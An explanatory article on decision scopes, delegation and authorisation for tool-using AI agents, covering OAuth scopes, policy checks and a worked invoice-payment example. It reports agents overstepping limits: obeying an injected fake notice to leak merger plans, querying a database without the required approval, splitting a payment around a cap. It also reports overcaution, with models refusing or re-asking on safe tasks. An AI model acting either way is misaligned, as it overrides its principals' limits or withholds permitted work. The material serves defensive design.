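# Decision scopes, delegation and authorisation records for deployed AI agents

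## Agents, credentials and authority

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools that can change things outside the system. People and organisations now use agents to send messages, change records, run code and spend money. Whoever gives an agent such work must decide beforehand what it may do, and may later have to show who allowed a particular action. A decision scope states what an agent may decide alone, what it must ask about and what it may not do. Delegation gives an agent limited authority to act for someone else, while both the agent and the party it acts for remain identifiable. An authorisation record shows who allowed an action, under which scope and rule, and when.

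Many of the methods for limiting an agent's authority are older than agents. Web services have issued limited access tokens for well over a decade, and the rule that a program should hold no more rights than its task needs is older still. These methods are harder to apply to agents because a language model, rather than a fixed program, picks the next action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, contrast an agent with a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against predefined resources. An agent turns a goal into calls, chooses among tools as it runs, and lets the output of one tool influence its next choice. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

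An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and gets its authority from. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. A company that runs an agent on its own customer mail is both principal and deployer. When the principal and deployer are different, their wishes can conflict. For example, a user may ask for something the deployer's policy forbids, or the deployer may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

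### One tool call, from request to outside service

An agent's model only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools and credentials, applies permissions and keeps traces. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) places the harness between model output and external action, and distinguishes it from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users). Usage of the term varies, even within Anthropic. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, tools, context management and guardrails in the harness, while its *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word only for instructions and guardrails and lists tools separately. The wider sense suits questions of authority better, because the credentials are stored in that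 software, not in the model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a date in a document on an online file service. The work then runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, here the document and the new text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."
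3. The harness reads the request, applies whatever rules the deployer has set, and runs the code behind the tool.
4. That code sends a request to the file service and attaches a credential, such as an access token.
5. The service checks the credential and then makes the change or refuses it.
6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request.

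*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file, Codex runs the command and appends the text to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. One sentence from the user may therefore lead to hundreds of separate requests to outside services, which can judge each request only by its credential and contents.

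The harness presents the credential at step 4, so the model does not need to see it. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, the host application enforces consent requirements and handles users' authorisation decisions. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client software inside the host to send its token with every web request, and the server to check that the token was meant for it. However, authorisation is optional in the standard, and these rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A tool that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent's software takes its credentials from its environment on the machine.

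The deployer's control over a tool call also depends on whose computers run the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the deployer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. The deployer can switch such a tool on or off but has no step for inspecting each call before it runs.

### Access tokens and scope strings

Such tokens are usually based on OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that the standard was designed to replace, in which users gave their passwords to other companies' applications. Each application could then reach far more of the account than it needed, for as long as the password worked. Users could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. A break-in at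 any application exposed the password and everything it protected.

OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. The customer, whom the standard calls the resource owner, logs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The authorisation server then issues an access token to the printing service, the client. The photo site, as resource server, releases the pictures when the printing service presents the token, and the printing service never learns the customer's password. When an agent does the work, its harness takes the printing service's place as the client.

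An access token is a string of characters that represents a grant of access with a certain scope and lifetime. It may be a reference that the service looks up, or it may contain the terms of the grant under a digital signature. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to the core OAuth standard, defines the bearer token, which the Model Context Protocol uses. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a secret key. The client sends it in a line of the web request that begins "Authorization: Bearer". A thief can therefore use a stolen token until it expires or someone revokes it.

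A token's scope is a list of short strings separated by spaces, such as "files.read files.write". Each string adds a range of access, and their order doesn't matter. Each authorisation server defines its own strings, with no central register, so one service may use "files.read" where the examples in the Model Context Protocol use "files:read". The authorisation server may grant a different scope from the one the client requests, but it must then report the granted scope to the client.

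The agent in the example can open the document but cannot correct the date if its token grants only "files:read". The file service should reject the edit with error 403 and the code "insufficient_scope", and name the missing scope, "files:write". This check is crude but dependable, because it does not rely on the model to identify its own permissions correctly.

Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope string such as "files.read" does not encode the task's purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, a limit on the number of calls, or an expiry when the task is done. The file service can establish that the token's holder may read files, but not that the user wanted these files read for this job.

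### Capability, permission and authority

Capability is what an agent can do with its tools. Permission is what the technical controls let it do. Authority is what the principal has entitled it to do. Any two of these can differ, although in a well-run system all three coincide for most actions, and people use the words interchangeably.

The agent with the read-only token has the capability to make the correction, since one of its tools can edit documents, and the user has asked for it, but the agent lacks permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of the reverse. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials and gets access to all the patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent has permission to use the video but lacks the capability, because it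 handles only text. It produces a diagnosis from the written notes, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks.

In the same paper, South and colleagues discuss using an agent to buy a flight. A user could paste credit card details into the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget. The agent could then spend more than it has authority to, and only the model's reliability would prevent it. They would instead have the agent buy through booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit, which turns the user's instruction into a permission.

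Permission without authority is harder to notice because no control fails. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise one contract and give it a token that covers every file in the account. If the agent also opens the payroll folder, no access check stops it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu attribute such cases to how technical systems represent authority. A credential may record that a system can perform a class of actions but omit the conditions and purposes the principal had in mind. The system can then act consistently with its authorisation and still depart from the original grant.

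An employee in the same position might hesitate at the payroll folder and ask. Anthropic trains its model Claude to pause in ambiguous situations too, and reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Bucci and Lu therefore overstate the case for current models when they argue that automated systems do not replicate this kind of judgement and act to the extent that their rules permit. But a model with a tendency to ask will not always do so, and the tendency offers little protection when the model has misread the situation and does not detect any ambiguity. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself.

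### Authentication, authorisation and audit

Authentication establishes who is acting, authorisation determines what they may do, and audit concerns what can be shown later. HTTP's terms blur the first two, since the header that carries a token is called "Authorization" and error 401, which a service returns for a missing or expired token, is called "Unauthorized". In practice, a 401 means authentication failed because the service has no valid credential, whereas a 403 for insufficient scope means authorisation failed because the service accepted the token as genuine but found the grant too narrow.

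Both the agent's identity and that of the person behind it need to be established, but neither shows whether the agent has authority to act. Surapani and colleagues note that a service may know exactly which agent sent a request without knowing whether the agent is allowed to carry it out for that user and task. Proving the user's identity is also not enough, since an agent can act for a real, logged-in user and still exceed what that user asked for.

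Audit can fail even when the other checks succeed. If several scripts and agents share one key, for example, an outside service that sees only the key cannot tell which of them acted. South and colleagues define auditability as the ability of all parties to inspect claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. Bucci and Lu also want a record of the authority behind an action and the conditions on it. The file service's log may show which token changed a date and when, and an intact log would satisfy much of the narrower definition. But an auditor would need a separate authorisation record to learn whether anyone had entitled the agent to make the change.

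### Least privilege and prompt injection

Least privilege means that a person or program should hold only the rights its task requires. The Model Context Protocol applies this principle by advising clients to request only the scopes they need, starting with a minimal set and asking for more when a server refuses a call. Each new request should also include the scopes requested before, so that the client keeps its earlier permissions. As a result, a long-running agent's access tends to grow unless someone reduces it.

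The principle is easier to apply to a payroll program, whose programmer knows which tables it will read, than to an agent, which works out its approach as it goes. Nobody can list in advance every right an agent's task will need, so a deployer has to choose between granting broad rights at the start and dealing with repeated interruptions later. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority at the moment of each action, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. They concede that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing a task's purpose in a form that an outside service could enforce.

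Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent processes, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its principal. It is a major practical reason for least privilege. An agent that has no means of sending mail, for example, cannot follow an instruction in a hostile email to forward the user's messages.

### The invoice example

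In this invented example, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives the instruction "pay the outstanding supplier invoices", and company policy lets it pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice without asking. The firm is both the agent's principal and its deployer.

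## What a decision scope specifies

The invoice agent's instruction and its 5,000 euro limit leave much of the job open. They do not settle which bank account the money comes from, what the agent should do with an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, or whether it may still make payments next week. A decision scope settles such points before the agent starts work. A full one covers:

- the actions the agent may take, such as reading an invoice or starting a payment
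- the resources it may use or change, such as one bank account
- limits on the arguments of each call, such as the amount or the recipient
- the purpose for which it may act
- the duration of its authority
- cumulative limits on what its actions may add up to
- a rule for when it must ask someone and when it must stop.

Surapani and colleagues call a similar document an "authorization envelope", which specifies how far the agent may pass on its authority. They would also restrict how much of a tool's output reaches the model, for example by removing sensitive fields. They treat duration as more than the lifetime of a token, because a token can remain valid after the task has ended. A call that was proper as the first step of a task may also be improper as the fiftieth.

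### Scope strings and structured requests

An OAuth scope string such as "payments:write" expresses only two of these parts, the action and, loosely, the resource. The token's expiry time gives a rough duration. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* gives the example of a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A, which is too specific for a scope string.

An extension to OAuth adds a structured field in which the client states what it wants to do. A sample payment request contains the amount, 123.50 euros, and the merchant's name and account number. The authorisation server asks the user to consent to these details, then enforces them together with the payment service. Each service's designers decide which details it accepts, so a payment service could add a monthly total. However, the standard's general-use fields cover locations, actions, types of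 data, identifiers and privileges, but not purpose or cumulative limits.

Some values don't exist yet when the user gives consent. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to pay out a quarter of a bank balance. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service derives the call it should expect from the text of the task, and can store the amount as a formula. If the balance is $400, the service accepts a payment of $100 but refers a payment of $101 to the user. The bank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure on the way.

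Sharma and colleagues also distinguish a standing limit from authority for a particular task. A firm may cap an agent at $500 per transaction, but a user who tells it to pay $100 has not authorised it to pay $499. Likewise, the invoice agent's limit does not authorise it to pay 4,900 euros on an invoice for 490.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope as the region of possible actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An action falls inside it only if it passes four tests, which they call predicates:

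- semantic: the action fits what the request meant
- evidentiary: it rests on sources that the policy accepts
- procedural: it follows a permitted method
- institutional: the agent's role gives it the authority to act.

With A for the available actions and σ, ε, π and ι for the four tests in that order, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one test falls outside, however well it does on the others.

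In the main example, a company asks an agent to rebook an employee's trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The semantic test requires the booking to be for the right traveller and to get them there before the meeting starts. The evidentiary test requires the current travel policy and airline availability data less than 15 minutes old. The procedural test sets the order of work, from retrieving the booking to holding a fare, and requires the agent to release the hold if nobody approves an exception. The institutional test lets the agent act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin and for a fare increase of up to 200. Within those terms, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it may not buy the ticket.

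The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The definition leaves the boundary vague because the envelope is a set, and an action either belongs to a set or does not. Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask about a fare increase close to the cap, but their sample policy has a single cut-off at 200. A deployer would have to write a separate condition for asking, such as "ask between 180 and 200".

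A second version of the envelope allows for uncertainty, since tests such as the semantic one often depend on judgement. An action then falls inside if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. A deployer might accept 80% confidence for a draft email and require 99% for a payment. The threshold applies to the probability that all four tests hold at once, which can be well below the system's confidence in each one. If the tests are independent and the system is 95% sure of each, the joint probability is about 81%, which is enough for the draft but far too low for the payment.

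The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It does not establish how to estimate the probability or where to set the threshold. If the agent's own model makes the estimate, it may well be overconfident when it has misread the request. This is less of a problem for payments than for most tasks, because software can compare amounts, dates and account numbers exactly, so only reading instructions and documents requires judgement.

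### Deciding on an agent and writing its policy

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) starts with the question of whether a task needs an agent. Before choosing a design, a team fills in an Agency Justification Record with six criteria. An agent is a strong candidate if the team can't specify the steps in advance, the material is unstructured and the work involves acting on outside systems. The team must also be able to measure progress, limit the harm, and state beforehand how much better the agent should perform than a simpler alternative.

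Arora and colleagues work through two examples. The first is a hospital discharge system in which a coordinating agent directs three others, which reconcile medication records, deal with insurers and bookings, and draft the patient's instructions. It meets all six criteria, and its target is to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. The second, an agent that reviews code changes, fails four of the six because its steps are largely predictable, its material is structured, it only reads from one repository, and the likely gain is small. Arora and colleagues recommend a simpler pipeline with a prompted model instead.

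A task that passes gets an Agentic Delegation Policy, which covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance and evolution. The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. Arora and colleagues fill in the policy for both examples, although the rejected code review agent would not get one in practice.

| Tier | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
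| Autonomous: the agent acts without review | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, retrieve schedules | Read code changes, run automated analysis, retrieve the style guide |
| Advisory: the agent proposes and a person approves | Flag medication discrepancies, draft discharge instructions | Draft comments for the developer |
| Prohibited: the agent never acts, whatever its instructions | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders | Merge code, change protected branches, alter the build and release settings |

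An action outside a delegation envelope may go ahead once someone with authority approves it, but an agent may not take an action in the prohibited tier even with approval. The discharge agent, for example, may not sign an order even if a clinician tells it to, so the clinician has to sign it. A deployer will usually want both kinds of limit.

The rest of the policy covers what a list of allowed actions would miss. The discharge agent must give up control if chart data is still missing after two hours or if a clinician overrides it. Arora and colleagues say the specification must cover the decision to "keep trying", and they call its omission a common source of runaway behaviour. The agent must delete the patient's details at the end of the episode and refer conflicts between its sub-agents to a clinician. After a model upgrade, the team must retest the boundaries between tiers.

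The record also lists conditions that rule out an agent however many criteria it meets, including irreversible or high-stakes actions. The agent in the hospital discharge example isn't ruled out because it never takes the final step, though a discharge would seem to be such an action. A team therefore needs a rough scope in mind before it can complete the justification. Arora and colleagues developed both documents with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested them on a real system.

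### Scope and autonomy level

People often describe an agent by how autonomous it is, which is a narrower matter than its scope. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
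2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot steer it.

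Feng and colleagues describe one agent at each of their five levels of autonomy. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent always has the same model and tools. At the first level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the fifth, the agent finds the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report. They also describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power. Another agent might have many tools but consult its user constantly.

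A level therefore specifies only one part of a decision scope, the rule for asking. Two payment agents could both work at the approver level, one with a limit of 500 euros and the other 500,000. A single agent may also need more than one level. The invoice agent's firm is close to an observer for a routine bill of 300 euros and an approver for one of 9,000.

### The invoice agent's scope in full

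The firm could write the scope as follows. All the figures except the 5,000 euro limit are new to the example.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Actions | Read invoices, orders, delivery notes and the supplier register; start payments; write to finance staff. Never add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. |
| Resources | The firm's purchase records, the supplier register and one payment account. |
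| Argument limits | Pay in euros, for no more than the sum still owed, to the account in the supplier register, with the invoice number as reference. |
| Purpose | Settle invoices that were outstanding at the time of the instruction and that match an order and a delivery. |
| Duration | Until the agent has paid or referred every such invoice, and no later than 6 p.m. that day. |
| Cumulative limits | Without approval, at most 5,000 euros on one invoice, 8,000 euros to one supplier in 30 days and 40,000 euros in one run. Earlier payments count. |
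| When to ask | Ask the finance manager before paying any part of an invoice that totals more than 5,000 euros, or before passing another cumulative limit. Ask if no order or delivery matches, if the bank details on the invoice differ from the register, or if the register entry changed in the last 30 days. |
| When to stop | Stop if the records are unavailable, or if the bank does not confirm a payment after one status check. |

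The last term prevents a double payment. A bank's system may carry out a payment but fail to report it, and an agent that tried again would pay the supplier twice.

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 9,000 euros and the agent pays it in two halves of 4,500. A rule that compares each payment with 5,000 euros allows both. The agent may split the payment without intending to evade the rule, if the payment tool rejects 9,000 euros and the model then tries another way to finish the task.

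Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that a list of allowed actions cannot prevent forbidden combinations of those actions if the check has no memory. In their example, an agent repairing a failed software release may select unreviewed code and may direct live traffic to the selected version, but it may not do both without a review in between. A check that receives only the request to direct traffic must give the same answer whether or not the review took place. A check of the final state would detect the problem only after both steps. Armesto and Kolb therefore add to their envelope a condition on the whole sequence of actions, covering cumulative risk and the separation of duties between people.

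The invoice agent's scope prevents the split at the start, because whether the agent must ask depends on the invoice's total. A running total alone would let the first 4,500 euros through and block the rest, leaving the supplier half paid. The supplier could also split the charge by sending two invoices for 4,500 euros each. Both are under the limit for one invoice, but the second would take the supplier past 8,000 euros in 30 days, so the agent would have to ask.

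Spending is easier to limit than what an agent learns by combining sources, because payments add up to a number. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer relationships that none of them discloses alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses the original task to limit how much an agent may learn this way. Of their seven requirements for agent authorisation, this is the one that existing systems satisfy least.

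Changed bank details test other parts of the scope. A regular supplier appears to send an invoice for 3,200 euros with a new account number, and the covering email says the company has changed banks. The amount, action and purpose are within the scope, but the sender may be a fraudster. The agent may pay only to the account in the register, so it must ask about the mismatch. In Armesto and Kolb's terms, the payment fails the evidentiary test because this firm does not accept an invoice as proof of where a supplier banks.

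The case is harder if a clerk has already copied the new account number into the register. The invoice and the register then agree, and only the 30-day condition makes the agent ask. Its question should include the old and new account numbers and the date of the change, so that the finance manager can check the change by ringing the supplier on a phone number the firm already had. If the agent asked only whether to pay the invoice, the manager would see a familiar name and a reasonable sum, and might approve the payment.

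### Reasons to pause

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the occasions when an agent should pause into three gaps. In a specification gap, the call lacks information the tool requires. For example, if a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" in a firm with two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm a fact that its next step depends on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails. In an authority gap, the next action would create a commitment or a serious change that nobody has explicitly approved, so the agent should describe the action and wait.

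On this scheme, the supplier's new account number is a verification gap and the 9,000 euro invoice is an authority gap. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should set, tool by tool, which actions need approval, because a model can misclassify what is sensitive. This is practical for a payroll system with a few operations, but they concede that labelling hundreds of different tools becomes a governance problem in itself.

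The study tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server management. In the 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should pause, and in the 24 safe ones the user had already supplied whatever was missing. The baseline prompt told the model to work efficiently and not delay. A second condition added advice to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. The third added checks outside the model before each tool call, including a separate model that judged whether the user had given approval. The first figure in each table cell is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or the system blocked it, and the second is the share of safe scenarios the agent completed without needless friction.

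| Model | Baseline | Prompt advice | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

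At baseline, Llama completed 22 of the 24 safe tasks but stopped at only half the hazards, while Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious and completed only 7 of the safe tasks. Adding advice to the prompt improved both measures for both Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini. But it reduced the number of safe tasks GPT-4o completed from 19 to one, because the model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

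The external checks produced the best safety figure for every model. Their effect on usability is less certain, because the prompt in that condition also added an instruction to proceed without asking again if the user had already approved the action. That instruction addresses the fault that had sharply lowered GPT-4o's score, and the study did not test it without the checks. It is unlikely to explain the safety gains, because it encourages the model to act.

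The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals. There are only 24 safe cases, so a single task changes the usability figure by four points. Newer models have since replaced several of the seven models tested. The results are good evidence that a sentence of advice in a prompt has unpredictable effects, but weaker evidence about how often a current agent would pause correctly in a real firm.

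### Open-ended tasks

The Agency Justification Record favours agents for tasks whose steps nobody can fix in advance, which are also the hardest tasks to write a scope for. One may object that a scope for such a task will be either too broad to protect anyone or too narrow to let the agent finish. Least privilege has the same problem because, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can know an agent's minimum rights until the task is specified.

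Even then, the agent may discover some of the rules only during the work. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a banking test in which a customer wants a card unlocked. The agent has to look up the bank's policy and the card's status to learn that a security hold forbids unlocking it.

Scoping permissions in advance can reduce risk, but it can also withhold permissions that a task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions it needs, using 600 office tasks for an invented company. Limiting permissions by department alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure that comes from granting every permission, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, about twice the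 maximum Noyan had set for real use.

Sharma and colleagues got better results by asking the user when a task was unclear. Of 100 test tasks, 71 were specific enough for PAuth to authorise without a question. The other 29 prompted a question because they left out a detail, such as the new amount of a rent payment. PAuth blocked all 634 calls that fell outside the tasks. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks in full, it authorised all 100. They describe the benchmark as favourable because its tasks are mostly clear and self-contained, so everyday requests would probably prompt more questions.

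These figures support the objection when it is applied to a complete list of permissions, but they don't show that a deployer can't set limits. At the start of each run, Zhu and Wang fix a contract that specifies forbidden outcomes, resource bounds, obligations and time limits. The agent can revise its plan within the contract, but a new subgoal can't add authority, and any change to the contract starts a new run. Their system allowed no forbidden outcomes in 48 test cases where the agent's plan had drifted from the task, and it completed all 48 legitimate counterparts. However, the contracts in these tests were already in structured form. Zhu and Wang don't address how to turn a vague request into a structured contract, and they require the principal or a trusted policy service to approve the result.

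That approval matters if a model drafts the scope. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may lead the model to request more than the user intended. The agent would then work within limits that an attacker helped write.

A scope can also change as the work proceeds. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should grow with evidence of its reliability, up to a fixed ceiling. Evidence that the agent can fabricate offers no security, so the ceiling has to be one the principal could accept from the outset. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that depend on risk for high-stakes tasks. Tight limits need not stop the work. In a single case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a model trained to give its sub-agents narrower access completed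 all five rounds of a land-survey task, while the untrained version completed four.

A firm that asks an agent to find out why sales fell last quarter cannot list every file the agent will need. But the firm can still limit the agent to read-only access, forbid it from contacting customers, cap its spending on outside data at 200 euros, and require it to ask before opening personnel records.

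## Where the boundary is enforced

A read-only rule or a spending cap has no effect until some part of the system applies it. A system can apply it in five places: the prompt, the list of tools the model receives, a policy check before each tool call, a sandbox around the agent's programs, and the permissions that the outside service grants.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026), a research survey, gives an example that helps to compare the places where the boundary can be enforced. A user lets an agent send an approved summary to one outside contact, Alice. While doing this, the agent reads a document that contains a request to copy in Bob, and the model may treat that request as part of its instructions.

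| Place | What it can express | If the model tries to email Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything that words can, such as "send the summary only to Alice" | The email goes out. |
| Tool list | Whether the agent has an email tool | The email goes out, because the task requires the tool. |
| Policy check | Which tool, with which arguments and, in some systems, after which events | The check refuses any recipient except Alice and returns a reason. |
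| Sandbox | Files, programs and network addresses | The email goes out if the agent can reach the mail service. |
| Outside service | Accounts, actions and resources that the service recognises | The email goes out under a general permission to send mail. A service that knows the permitted recipient can refuse. |

### Text in the prompt

A prompt can state limits that are hard to put into code, such as "do not discuss the merger with anyone outside the legal team". But the harness passes that sentence to the model along with emails, web pages and tool results, and only the model interprets it. If the model overlooks the sentence, misinterprets it or acts on a later claim that the limit no longer applies, no other component can enforce the limit. The harness then runs the forbidden call like any other, with a valid credential.

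Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, tested whether GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, would obey an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. A document it had to summarise contained a fake system notice claiming that executives had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The model sent the plans in all five trials.

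Prompt limits can also fail without an attacker. In another of their tests, a team of agents had instructions to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US drug database. Over 15 trials, the agents made 40 queries without approval.

Stronger models break such rules less often, but they still break them. Palumbo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro act as customer service agents, with the company's policy in the prompt. Before each tool call ran, a separate check compared it with the researchers' formal version of the policy. The check blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials.

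Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to put their principal's instructions first reduces such attempts, and they recommend it as a first filter. But this training gives no guarantee, and it leaves no evidence that anyone made a policy decision. They add that training optimises a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, which is a reason to put the boundary outside the model.

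### The list of tools

If the deployer leaves a tool out, the harness has no code to run for it, so the agent can't use it even if the model misreads its instructions. This limit is strong but coarse. Removing the email tool to stop the agent from writing to Bob also stops it from writing to Alice. Leaving a tool out doesn't restrict what the remaining tools can do, so an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a command line may still be able to send email.

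The list of permitted tools can change with the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. A model chose the permitted tools based only on the user's request, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.1% to 3.1%. Such a filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the task.

A list's reliability also depends on how well the deployer knows each tool. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same, so someone has to review the existing permissions when a tool's behaviour changes.

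### A policy check before each call

The harness, or a gateway between it and the tools, can check each proposed call against written rules, then allow it, refuse it, or refer it to a person or a classifier. Because software applies the rules, it refuses a forbidden call even if the model has misread them, and the agent can use the stated reason to try something else.

The check protects only the calls that pass through it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a startup's paper about its own product, describes a design in which the program that runs the tools accepts only actions with a signed approval from the checker. In the startup's test, none of 10,000 direct calls without an approval succeeded. Blocking direct calls is important because a misled model may keep trying a forbidden action. Under one policy in the merger test, the model tried to send the forbidden email nine times in five trials.

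Zhu and Wang's proof implies that the check also needs a history of the agent's actions to catch forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider.

### PCAS: checking a call against its history

Palumbo and colleagues built such a check, PCAS, which a revised version of their paper renames FORGE. It works as follows.

1. Software records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with links from the earlier events it may depend on.
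2. Rules attach labels to some events. A file from outside the company might count as untrusted and a salary list as secret. Any event that depends on a labelled one inherits its label.
3. Before a call runs, PCAS gathers everything the call depends on, directly or through other events, and verifies the identity of the principal.
4. It evaluates the rules and releases or blocks the call. If one rule allows the call and another denies it, the denial wins.

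The rules are in a variant of Datalog, a logic language. One of them reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The rule denies any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted content and secrets. In the merger test, a similar rule stopped every leak, and the agent still completed the legitimate email in all five trials.

The graph is especially useful when several agents work in parallel. A chronological log might show that a supervisor gave approval before a database query was made, but not whether that approval covered the agent that made the query.

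PCAS can also make an agent do work it has skipped. In a demonstration, the rules blocked a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan had covered every recent edit. The agent ran the scan, which found a flaw that would have let attackers send commands to the database. It fixed the flaw, passed a second scan and published the code.

The first version of the PCAS paper reports that the system raised compliance on customer service tasks from 48% to 93%, with no policy violations in the monitored runs. If both results are right, the compliance figure must count more than violations, and the remaining 7% were probably tasks that agents failed for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because only the unmonitored agents had the policy in their prompts.

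The revised version has a cleaner test, which covers all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark. Three models each attempted every task four times with the monitor and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The policy was in the prompt in every trial. With the monitor, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

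These gains are much smaller than the earlier figures would suggest, though they measure something different. They came from tasks where PCAS intervened. On airline tasks where it blocked a model at least once, that model's success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while the rate on the other airline tasks stayed at 84.8%. Refusals that included a reason often led the agent to finish the task in a permitted way.

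Task success is an imperfect sign of compliance because the benchmark mostly grades the final result. In 17 of the unmonitored retail trials, the agent broke policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, yet 13 of those trials still got full marks.

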